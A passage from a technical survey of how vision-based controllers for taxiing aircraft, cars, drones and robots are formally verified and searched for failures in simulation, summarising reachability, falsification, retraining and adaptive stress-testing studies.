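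They also followed the cells forward from all states within 10 metres and 10° of the centreline. The reachable set shrank and, after 16 seconds, stopped changing. By then it contained only states near the centre with small heading errors, and an aircraft that reaches those states stays within them.

The network in this proof is the same one that Julian and colleagues attacked with pixel changes of 0.035, which made the aircraft leave the runway. The results don't conflict, because the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The proof also leaves out most of the environment perturbations that matter on a real runway, since the latent variables represent position along the runway, not sun or rain. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

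### Why the sets grow too fast

In the example above, the lower limit of 0.9° comes from combining the smallest heading error in the cell with the strongest steering. But the steering is strongest where the heading error is largest. If each state keeps its own steering angle, θ ends up between 1.1° and 1.5° and the aircraft can reach four cells, not six. The tool also treats each of these cells as entirely reachable, even if the aircraft can reach only a corner of it. Both errors carry over into the next step.

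Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by analysing the equations of motion together with the two networks, which preserves the link between state and steering. They reduce the second by combining two or three rounds of the loop into one calculation and rounding to whole cells only at the end. From a single starting cell, the original method reached 55 cells after two steps, while the improved one reached 25. The original method's reachable set eventually settled at 661 cells, and the two-step version's at 240.

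Their other test is a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, with images that have 24 times as many values as the runway image. The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 metres of distance by 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the controller acts 20 times a second. Analysing one step at a time, they could not prove a single cell safe, not even the one where the car is almost 60 metres away and barely moving. That car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but this is enough to reach the next cell, and the method then counts that whole cell as reachable. The analysis therefore allows the car to advance 0.6 metres every step, or 12 metres per second, until it hits the obstacle.

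Chaining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and chaining three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. A slower controller was easier to verify because the car moves further between roundings. At 5 actions per second, only 3.5% of all cells remained undecided, although the number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%. Cai and colleagues also analysed a controller with transformer layers, which let every part of an image influence every other part. At 10 actions per second, they proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided.

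### Working backwards from the failure

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal used a simulator instead of a generator. It rendered an image at every point of a grid over the aircraft's states, with 101 values each for offset, heading error and position along the runway. They ran the taxiing network on all of these images, just over a million, to get a table with one control command for each state.

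Let V(x) be the smallest distance to the runway's edge during a run that starts in state x, with negative values for positions beyond the edge. This is the robustness value ρ for a 10-metre limit, written as a function of the starting state. Simulating a run from every grid point would give V directly. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead works backwards in time. If x′ is the state one step after x, then with k steps left

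V_k(x) = min(10 − |d|, V_{k−1}(x′)).

The margin over the whole run is the smaller of the present margin and the margin over the rest of the run. In continuous time this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which software solves on the grid. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway.

The analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering the images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that separate simulations from all grid points would have taken 67.5 days. Their result is an approximation, not a proof, because it does not bound the network's output between grid points, which are 1.5 metres apart along the runway. They also repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of d and θ to identify the states that are unsafe only with the real network, which are the ones to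 inspect.

Many of these starting states lay near the runway's edges, where a camera pointing away from the centre captures little of the runway. A less obvious group lay about 110 metres along the runway. In images from one of these runs, Chakraborty and Bansal saw that the network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. When they covered the marking with a tarmac-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly from the same starting state. At 9 pm it taxied correctly without the patch, because the marking was too dark to see. At 190 metres, the aircraft failed from some states near the left edge only at night, when the network could not detect the centreline.

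A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one failure caused by the marking. The proof by Katz and colleagues probably could not have revealed this failure even for the same network. They trained their image generator on images from a stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway, so if both papers measure from the same end, none of those images included the marking.

Chakraborty and Bansal also studied a wheeled robot that crosses rooms towards a goal, using colour images rendered from scans of real buildings. The robot's state has five components, so the grid has about 24 million points and the calculation took 6.5 days. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs when it started close to them, and it headed for gaps narrower than its body. In one corridor it drove into a wall. When they recoloured that wall to match another, the network steered towards open floor.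 The network also ignored a glass door with a low wooden frame, where the floor behind was visible through the glass.

Each of these tables holds for fixed environment settings. A different hour or heavier rain requires rendering the whole grid again, and an environment with five varying parameters would need too many images to render this way.

### Positions that share an image

A digital camera has finitely many pixels, so a small enough movement leaves the image unchanged. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use this to obtain proofs without analysing the network. Wherever the image is the same, the controller gives the same command, so the network only has to be run once for each image.

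Their scenes consist of coloured triangles. The image stays the same as long as every corner of every triangle stays in its pixel. For a corner at distance D, the camera can move sideways through a range of

(pixel width × D) / focal length.

The road-following drone's camera has a 35 mm focal length and produces images 49 pixels wide, so for a corner 10 metres away this range is about 15 centimetres. Every corner adds limits, and the region that satisfies them all shrinks as the scene gets more detailed. The algorithm divides the starting region into such pieces, runs the network once for each, moves each piece according to the network's output and divides the result again. It repeats these steps until every piece has passed the target plane 9.5 metres ahead or one has hit an obstacle.

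The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the basic algorithm exceeded its 30-minute limit on most of the larger scenes. A second version merges pieces with the same command and, when a merged piece hits something, checks whether the collision could really happen. It gave a definite answer for every scene that Habeeb and colleagues tried, the largest of which had 286 triangles. But the starting regions were cubes of only one cubic centimetre, and in one scene they had to shrink the region to a quarter of that. They also modelled the drone as a point that always faces the same way, and kept the colours and lighting in each scene fixed.

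### Generators since 2025

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the overapproximation to the latent variables. A latent variable without physical meaning has no natural range, so the tool has to allow a wide one, and the generator then produces images the camera never would. Their generator has no latent variables and outputs exactly one image per state. They trained it to match the simulator's images, with more weight on pixels that influence the controller, and to make the controller respond to the generated images as it does to the simulator's.

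On a braking task and three standard control exercises, this narrowed the computed range of the robustness value by factors of 1.9 to 69 compared with a GAN. In one exercise, steering an underpowered car up a hill, training on the controller's actions cut the error in those actions from 0.248 to 0.018. Geng and colleagues warn that putting too much weight on the actions produces a generator that fits the controller rather than the camera. The larger drawback for studying environment perturbations is that the generator produces only one image per state, so it can't represent changes in weather.

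Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep the latent variables z but tie them to physical quantities such as lighting. During training, the simulator records the value of each quantity along with the image, so a proof over a range of z covers a known range of physical conditions. The state determines the layout of the picture, and z only rescales and shifts its values, which suits changes in brightness better than a shadow that moves with the sun.

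They also combined several verification methods, including a backward analysis from the unsafe states, and applied them to the braking task of Cai and colleagues with its original greyscale generator. They decided all 10,000 cells, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. Only one of the 3,868 previously undecided cells was unsafe, so the earlier uncertainty came almost entirely from loose bounds. Most of the unsafe cells do not indicate a fault in the network, because no controller could avoid the obstacle from nearly a third of the states. At full braking the simulated car decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so it needs v²/15.9 metres to stop from speed v.

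The complete greyscale analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. For colour images, with the new generator, Akinwande and colleagues had decided just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours. They estimated distance with a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels, because a network with attention layers, like those in a transformer, is harder to bound. In about ten hours they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network but only 10 with the attention network from the original benchmark. The convolutional network was easier to verify but less accurate, misjudging distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

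### Whether the images are the right ones

All these results hold for images produced by a generator or a simulator. Using a generator leaves two gaps, one between the generator and the simulator it imitates, and one between the simulator and the real world. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. They defend the method as a way to go beyond simulations and tests, which check only finitely many runs.

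Katz and colleagues try to measure the first gap. For each training image, they compute the distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. Recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance. For their final generator, the training image with the largest distance differed from its nearest generated image by a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line.

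Recall cannot reveal conditions that are missing from the training images, and it does not limit how much image errors affect the aircraft. The perturbations of 0.035 per pixel that took the aircraft off the runway correspond to a distance of at most 0.035 × √128, or about 0.4, and Katz's slides plot recall for distances up to 2.5. There is no reason to expect a generator's errors to point in the most harmful direction, and in simulated runs the aircraft behaved much the same with generated images as with those from the flight simulator. This evidence is not enough for a proof. A proof could instead cover every image within some small distance of a generated one, which would give pixel bounds a clear purpose. Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with pixel bounds as future work.

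Akinwande and colleagues compare their generator's images with simulator images held out of training. On a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, their generator scored 0.82 for the colour version of the braking task, and the earlier generator scored 0.49. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces, and propose training on real camera images next.

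Habeeb and colleagues don't use a learned generator, but their triangles are still a model of the world. They suggest reconstructing real test tracks as triangle scenes, and they cite track tests by Fremont, Kim and colleagues in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. That supports using simulators, but a proof that covers every run in a simulator doesn't carry over to the track if even one run goes differently there.

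*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) provides probabilistic guarantees instead of certain ones. The method tests statistically whether a model of the vision system is sound, computes a lower bound on the probability that the whole system stays safe, and then tests whether the model still holds in a new environment. If it doesn't, the engineer learns that the bound no longer applies. The paper also considers neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats, which are photorealistic scene models built from photographs. These could make the images more like those from a real camera, but the paper describes whether such models are sound enough to support a proof as an open question. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) is about computing everything that is visible in a Gaussian splat scene.

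## Searching simulator settings for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a run in which the controller violates its specification. One such run is enough to show a violation, whereas a proof that the controller meets its specification has to cover every run. Falsification needs only a simulator that draws the scene and moves the vehicle, so testers can use it on networks and cameras that no verification tool can handle. However, a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

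### From settings to a score

In the simplest kind of search, the environment settings e stay the same for the whole run. (Disturbances that change during a run need other methods.) The tester chooses the parameters that describe the scene, gives each a range, and writes down the specification. A program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a value for every parameter.
2. Simulate a run in that scene, with the controller in the loop.
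3. Compute the robustness value ρ of the run.
4. Record a failure if ρ is negative, and use the scores so far to pick the next values.

For a rule such as "always within 1.5 metres", ρ is the smallest margin during the run. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give rules for scoring more complicated requirements. "And" becomes a minimum, "not" a change of sign, "always" a minimum over time and "eventually" a maximum over time. For runs that start far from the centreline, Fremont and colleagues weakened Boeing's 1.5-metre rule and gave the aircraft the first 10 seconds of a 30-second run to come within the limit. Their version becomes

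ρ = max over s from 0 to 10 of [ min over t from s to 30 of (1.5 − |d(t)|) ].

Increasing s leaves fewer moments to take the minimum over, which can't lower the minimum, so s = 10 always gives the maximum. The score is therefore the smallest margin after the first 10 seconds.

Step 1 can use a simple grid, but a full grid with ten values for each of six parameters takes a million runs, which is almost a year of simulated driving at 30 seconds per run. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit with several alternatives. Random draws need fewer runs but leave gaps. A Halton sequence covers the range more evenly. In base 2, it is built by writing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in binary and reversing their digits after the binary point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. For a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the first five runs would simulate noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am and 1:30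 pm.

Random draws and Halton sequences choose settings without using earlier scores. Cross-entropy sampling draws settings from a broad distribution, keeps those with the lowest ρ, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and next tries a setting where a low ρ seems likely or where the model's predictions are still very uncertain.

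In one of the toolkit's examples, a car must steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the lane change begins when this distance drops below 15 metres. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's cruising speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the moving car crashed. An engineer can act on a result like this, for example by adding orange cars to the training images.

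### A perfect classifier and one that is always wrong

In many situations the picture given to the network makes no difference to the outcome, so running a full simulation for every possible picture would be wasteful. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's method, compositional falsification, avoids most of these simulations by splitting the problem into one part without pictures and one part without motion.

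1. Replace the network by a classifier that is always right, and find the set U⁺ of starting conditions from which the system meets its specification.
2. Replace it by a classifier that is always wrong, and find the corresponding set U⁻.
3. Compute the region of uncertainty, U⁺ \ U⁻, which contains the starting conditions that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second.
4. Generate pictures only for conditions in this region, and collect those that the real network misclassifies.
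5. Simulate the complete system with these pictures, and report every run with a negative ρ.

Conditions outside U⁺ are failures too, but a better network wouldn't prevent them. Steps 1 and 2 need little computation because they involve only a few numbers, such as speed and distance. A tool finds the two sets by sampling, so their boundaries are approximate.

The main example is an emergency braking system for a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. A radar measures distances below 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier, and enters a warning mode if the classifier detects a vehicle. The region of uncertainty therefore contains only starting distances above 30 metres.

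For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues placed a car in a picture of a desert road and described each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran two networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 pictures spread evenly across these settings, then interpolated between the outputs to map where each network fails. On 300 random test pictures, the map's predictions differed from the network's actual outputs in 8.7% of cases for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road.

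They then simulated the full system with AlexNet, and in two cases moved the other car sideways to where AlexNet would recognise it.

| Speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Position of the other car | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Middle | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Middle | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | Right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Middle | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | Left | 12.41 |

The specification here was only that the cars don't collide, so ρ is the smallest distance between them during the run. Some values are negative because the simulation lets the car keep driving past the point of impact. With the same speed and distance, the outcome changed with the other car's sideways position, which is good evidence that the network's mistake caused the collisions. Dreossi and colleagues' 2018 paper requires a distance of 2 metres instead, which lowers every ρ by 2 but doesn't change any verdict in the table.

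Other mistakes were harmless. At 25 miles per hour and 45 metres, AlexNet also missed the car, but the system still braked in time and ρ was 7.67. Inception-v3 missed a car less than 5 metres away, in the middle of a cluster of pictures that it classified correctly, but at that distance the brake relies on the radar. In a vehicle with only a camera, the same mistake could cause a crash.

The method assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst possible one. This is plausible for a stationary obstacle, since missing it in more frames can only delay braking. But a steering network outputs numbers, which can be wrong in many ways, and being wrong all the time isn't necessarily the worst. For example, a controller that overcorrects can stay close to the centreline under a constant error but swing widely under an alternating one. In such a system, step 3 could exclude conditions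 in which a mixture of right and wrong estimates causes a failure.

### Retraining on the failures

If a search finds images that lead to collisions, the network can be trained on them. Dreossi and colleagues tried this with a second braking system, in Udacity's driving simulator, where the obstacle is a cow. The network classified images as "cow" or "not cow" and was right on 95% of the images held out from its training set of 800. The search varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation, and the amount of red in the image. Most of the misclassified images led to collisions in the simulator.

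After retraining with such images, the network classified about 92% of the validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues report that the car still hit the cow in the harmful configurations, but at a lower speed, because the network detected the cow and the car began to brake earlier.

These results are compatible because accuracy is an average over images, while a collision depends on the few frames in which there is still room to brake. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 8 m/s², so that it needs 14 metres to stop. If the network first detects the cow at 5 metres, the car hits it at 12 metres per second. If the network detects it at 10 metres, the car hits it at 8 metres per second. Both runs violate the specification, but the second collision has less than half the energy of the first.

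Dreossi and colleagues also tried a loss function that penalizes only confident mistakes. One version raised accuracy on the harmful images to 89%, compared with 11% for a version that also penalized low-confidence mistakes, but accuracy on the original test images fell from 69% to 50%. They describe the experiment as very preliminary. The network may only have changed which answer it favors when it is unsure, a less encouraging explanation than the one they give. With two possible answers, guessing would achieve 50%, and the reported log loss of 0.70 is close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the value for a network that assigns both answers equal probability.

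### Boeing's taxiing network

Fremont and colleagues applied the VerifAI toolkit to Boeing's TaxiNet in the X-Plane simulator. Six parameters described each run:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Offset from the centreline | up to 8 m to either side |
| Starting point along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Initial heading error | up to 30° |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

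They wrote these ranges in Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. A Scenic program can also rule out impossible combinations, and this one allowed rain only with cloud types that produce it.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. Of more than 4,000 random runs, only 55.2% met the weakened requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. When the testers repeated the failed runs with the true values of d and θ in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the steering law was adequate and the failures came from the network.

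To find the causes, they plotted ρ against each parameter. The aircraft did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway if it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear.

A third pattern was harder to explain. At 8 in the morning the network did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 in the afternoon it was the other way round. Brightness couldn't explain this, because the network did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues noticed in images from different times that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make it much fainter. They fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows on and once with them switched off in the simulator.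 The strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

This experiment is more informative than the failure count because it changes only one thing. The testers varied the time of day and the clouds, and the simulator drew the resulting shadow, which was not itself one of the six parameters. A search over image corruptions would have found this problem only if someone had thought to paint aircraft shadows onto the runway.

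Retraining helped more here than it had with the cow. All versions used the same number of training images. The network in the first row is a copy of the original, and Fremont and colleagues trained this copy themselves using Boeing's instructions.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the six ranges | 82% | 3.9% |
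| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes at the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

With about 4,000 runs per row, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but not the drop from 3.9% to 0.6%. Training on more varied scenes also removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but it didn't solve the problem at the crossing. The version with extra images from the crossing rarely left the runway, but it typically still strayed several metres, and it did worse on the rest of the runway than the two versions above it in the table.

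Extra training on failures alone could even make a network worse. Fremont and colleagues continued training the 82% network with a fifth more scenes. It reached 85% when the extra scenes were random, stayed at 82% when they came from the distribution of failures that cross-entropy sampling had found, and fell to 73% when they all came from the crossing.

They note that a 14% failure rate would be far too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy. The improvement was also measured only in the ranges of conditions that the new training images came from, so the table doesn't show how the retrained networks would do in snow or on another runway.

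### Training a generator to find bad settings

A search usually ends with a list of individual failures. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, wanted a program that can produce as many new failures as the tester likes. They run the controller in random settings and keep the 100 settings with the worst scores. They then train a generative adversarial network on these lists of settings, instead of on images, so its generator learns to produce similar settings. In a second version, called boosting, they add the generator's output to the pool of candidates and repeat the procedure.

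The method treats the simulator and the controller as black boxes, and Hamdi and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In the first, which has no closed loop, the detector YOLOv3 had to recognise objects in rendered scenes with eight parameters, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. In the second, a network drove a car through the CARLA simulator, and the parameters changed the camera's height and pitch, and the weather. In the third, a drone raced through gates, and the parameters moved the anchor points that define the track.

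The fooling rate is the share of proposed settings in which the network scores at or below a threshold. The threshold is 30% confidence in the right label for the detector, three of five routes completed for the car, and 70% of the gates passed for the drone.

| Task | Random settings | Gaussian process regression | Generator with boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, average of 12 classes | 45.7% | 45.3% | 80.5% |
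| Driving straight | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving with one turn | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving between two random points | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone track with 3 anchor points | 22% | 74% | 86% |
| Drone track with 4 anchor points | 30% | 94% | 98% |
| Drone track with 5 anchor points | 16% | 44% | 92% |

Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method that predicts the score from the settings, did as well as the generator on the driving tasks, which had only three parameters. The generator did better on the tasks with more parameters. The driving study probably stopped at three because each score took 15 minutes to compute, so 1,000 scores took 250 hours of computing.

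A generator could achieve a fooling rate of 100% by proposing the same bad setting every time. Hamdi and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much the generated values varied and comparing them with the training examples. The generator may still miss some kinds of failure. In the task of driving between two random points, 463 of the 1,000 initial settings fooled the network, but the generator learned from only the worst 100, and milder weaknesses might not appear among them.

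Weather mattered least in the driving tasks, but small changes to the camera's height and pitch were enough to make the car fail. Boeing's network was very sensitive to clouds and time of day. The driving network had apparently learned to cope with different weather, but it had only seen the road from one camera position. A manufacturer would run into this problem when fitting the same network to a taller car.

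### Simulators that learn from recordings

People built X-Plane and CARLA by hand, which limits how closely their scenes resemble real ones. Newer simulators learn from camera recordings instead. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a recorded place as many soft blobs, each with a position, a shape and a colour. As *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them, and this calculation is differentiable. A search could therefore compute how each blob affects a pixel without rendering the scene twice for every parameter. But the colours come from the recording, so lowering the sun would mean recolouring the scene and adding new shadows.

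A world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the vehicle's planned movement. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a closed loop in which the model produces images, the driving policy plans a movement, and the model uses this movement to produce the next images. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports a similar setup in which the generated views feed Xiaomi's own driving software. These models do the same job as the small image generators used in proofs, but for several cameras and whole streets. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) lists generating rare and dangerous scenes as one of their main uses.

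Other generators produce the traffic rather than the pictures. Many are diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into a plausible example in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) trains one to generate varied, realistic failures of an automated car at a four-way intersection, given any initial traffic situation. Like the generator of Hamdi and colleagues, the model needs no outside data set and no knowledge of the system under test. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covers other generators, including RADE, which generates the movements of all vehicles together at a risk level the tester sets, and DiffRoad, which generates the roads.

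A simulator can produce realistic images and still show the wrong thing when the car turns. Xiaomi's tests on a public data set used two scores, FID and FVD, that compare generated images and videos with real ones, and a model can do well on such scores despite these errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that world models can respond incorrectly when the car departs from the recorded behaviour. This matters especially for falsification, because in a failing run the car often does something that no recorded driver did.

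The other road users pose a similar problem. In the closed-loop tests of *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), they follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind won't slow down, and a resulting collision would show little about the controller. The tests start only 1.2 seconds before the event of interest, which leaves less time for such discrepancies to build up. Learned traffic models that react to the tested car are not necessarily better. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that existing models are biased towards scenes in which they control every vehicle, whereas in a test, separate software controls one of the vehicles. A model with a high realism score could therefore still be a poor environment for training a driving policy.

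A search makes such errors more serious because it selects for them. Suppose a controller is safe in every setting, with a true margin of 1 metre, and the simulator's error in ρ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Each run then has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of showing a false failure. The chance of at least one false failure is 35% in 1,000 independent runs and 99% in 10,000. An optimiser that steers towards low scores will find them sooner than random sampling would. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* makes the same point about adversarial search in general, and calls for strong constraints on which scenarios count as valid.

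The evidence that simulated failures also occur in reality is encouraging but comes from narrow tests. Hamdi and colleagues photographed a toy car from an angle that their generator had proposed, and YOLOv3 gave it the same wrong label as the rendered car. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) used rendered scenes to test networks that describe what is happening inside a car. The search found more failures than random testing, and most of them also occurred in real settings. Neither test involved a closed loop. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tested a small rover by disturbing regions of the image rather than the scene. It reports that 95% of the failures predicted by simulation also occurred on the real robot, but that the simulation missed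 a third of the real failures.

### Who chooses the parameters

In every study above except those with learned traffic, the testers chose which parameters to vary. Fremont and colleagues originally had more than six, including the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but they dropped the tyre mark after finding that it had almost no effect. Removing parameters is reasonable when each one makes the search harder, but which ones matter depends on the network. Another version of TaxiNet might be affected by tyre marks but not by shadows.

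The simulator also limits the list. X-Plane appeared to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the range began there and the study has no data on light drizzle. Varying the rain setting also can't reveal a problem with wet tarmac unless the simulator draws the reflections.

One way to choose parameters is to start from a real failure. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues recreated a March 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit an automated car going straight. Two lanes of stationary traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The researchers varied the cars' initial positions to find how early a warning from the intersection would have to arrive to prevent the crash. This kind of search covers close variations of an accident known to be possible, but it does not look for new kinds of accident.

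The choice of ranges matters as much as the choice of parameters. The TaxiNet runs started up to 8 metres from the centreline and at angles of up to 30° to it. Fremont and colleagues chose these limits so that a well-steered aircraft could always recover in time, and they found that starting far out or at an extreme angle contributed to some failures. With narrower ranges, the same network would have had a lower failure rate. A manufacturer testing its own product could narrow the ranges to report a lower failure rate, so the rate is of little use unless the ranges are reported with it.

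### Whether the failures are likely

The robustness value ρ measures how badly a run goes, not how often such a run occurs. Suppose a controller leaves the runway by 5 metres in a combination of light and weather that occurs once a century, and exceeds its limit by 10 centimetres every sunny afternoon. An optimiser that minimises ρ will return the first failure. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* distinguishes finding failures from estimating real-world risk, which requires knowing how often each scenario occurs.

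If p(e) is the probability of a setting in actual use, the probability of failure is the sum of p(e) over all settings with negative ρ. Running the simulator on random draws from p estimates this probability directly. If 300 such runs contain no failure, the true failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 300 runs without failure less than 5% of the time. This bound does not apply to settings chosen by an optimiser, because they are not random draws from p.

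A tester can still estimate the failure rate from settings drawn from another distribution q by weighting each failure by p(e)/q(e), but a distribution that produces many failures can give a poor estimate. After about 1,200 runs on the first retrained version of TaxiNet, cross-entropy sampling put 79% of its draws between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway. Uniform sampling puts 10% there, so a failure in this stretch gets a weight of 0.10/0.79, or 0.13. The stretches from 200 to 1,200 metres and from 1,600 to 2,000 metres make up 70% of the runway but received only about 1% of the draws. Each failure there gets a weight of about 70, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate drastically.

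Even the uniform distribution doesn't describe how aircraft use a runway. An aircraft that taxis the whole length of the runway passes the crossing on every trip. In the tests of the original network, 7.5% of the starting points were near the crossing, from 1,350 to 1,500 metres. Most runs began elsewhere and ended after 30 seconds, many without reaching the crossing.

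## Searching for likely sequences of disturbances

A search that keeps the disturbance settings fixed throughout each run can't find a failure that requires a gust from the left followed six seconds later by one from the right. If the disturbance can change at every step, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With six options per step, a 46-step run has about 6 × 10³⁵ possible sequences.

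Many of the failures a search can find would be of little use to an engineer. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no controller could avoid. Since a search can almost always find some failure of this kind, they look for the most probable failure instead. Their method, adaptive stress testing, trains a second learner to choose the disturbances and rewards it for making the system fail by the most probable sequence.

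### The most probable path to a failure

At each step the learner chooses a disturbance a(t), the simulator advances by one step with the controller in the loop, and the learner receives a reward. The tester supplies a disturbance model p, which gives the probability density of every disturbance and can come from data or from expert judgement. The learner's task is to

maximise p(a(0)) · p(a(1)) · … · p(a(T−1)), subject to the run ending in a failure.

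Multiplying the densities assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, not a product, so the reward uses logarithms. Julian and colleagues used this version for the taxiing aircraft:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has reached a failure | 0 |
| The run continues | log p(a) |
| The run ends without a failure | −α − β · Dist |

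Dist measures how far the final state was from a failure. Because α and β are very large, the learner first searches for any failure and only then for a more probable one. Among runs that don't end in failure, the distance term favours those that came closer. A worse failure gets no extra reward, so ending 30 metres off the runway is no better than ending 1 metre off. A search that minimises the robustness value ρ would instead favour the 30-metre run.

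The most probable path is easy to calculate for a simple loop. Suppose again that d(t+1) = 0.9 d(t) + w(t), and that the pushes w are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The density of a sequence then falls as the sum of its squared pushes rises. Moving from the centreline to 1.5 metres off it in a single push gives a sum of 2.25, while a constant push of 0.21 metres over 12 steps gives 0.52. The smallest possible sum is 0.43, from pushes that start very small and grow by a ninth at each step, reaching 0.285 metres at the end. If the standard deviation of w is 0.1 metres, the growing sequence is about 130 times as probable as the constant push. With a camera and a neural network in the loop, no such formula exists, so the learner has to find the sequence by trial.

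### One number per image

A disturbance to the 8 × 16 greyscale runway image consists of 128 numbers, too many for the learner to choose at every step. Julian and colleagues had the learner choose one signed number, δ, and used a verification tool called Marabou to compute the pixel changes. A positive δ stands for the change of at most δ per pixel that raises the rudder command most, and a negative δ stands for the change of the same maximum size that lowers it most. Marabou can check whether any allowed change raises the command by more than a given ε and, if so, return one that does. They ran this check for ten values of ε in parallel and narrowed the range until they knew the largest possible ε to within 0.003.

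Most of the experiments used Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from one state near the centreline, adds a branch for each δ it tries and estimates the branch's value by simulating how the run might continue. It returns most often to branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. The search took one to six hours. Julian and colleagues also trained a network to predict the value of each δ in any state. Training took 24 to 36 hours, but the network could then be used from any starting point on the taxiway.

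With the failure limit again at 10 metres from the centreline, and runs ending after 200 metres at the latest, the tree search gave these results:

| Options for δ | δmax | Steps to failure | Average size of δ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | No failure found | – | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | 0.028 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 24 | 0.029 | −123.0 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | 0.035 | −147.9 |
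| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | 0.040 | −98.1 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | 0.030 | −215.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | 0.028 | −249.5 |

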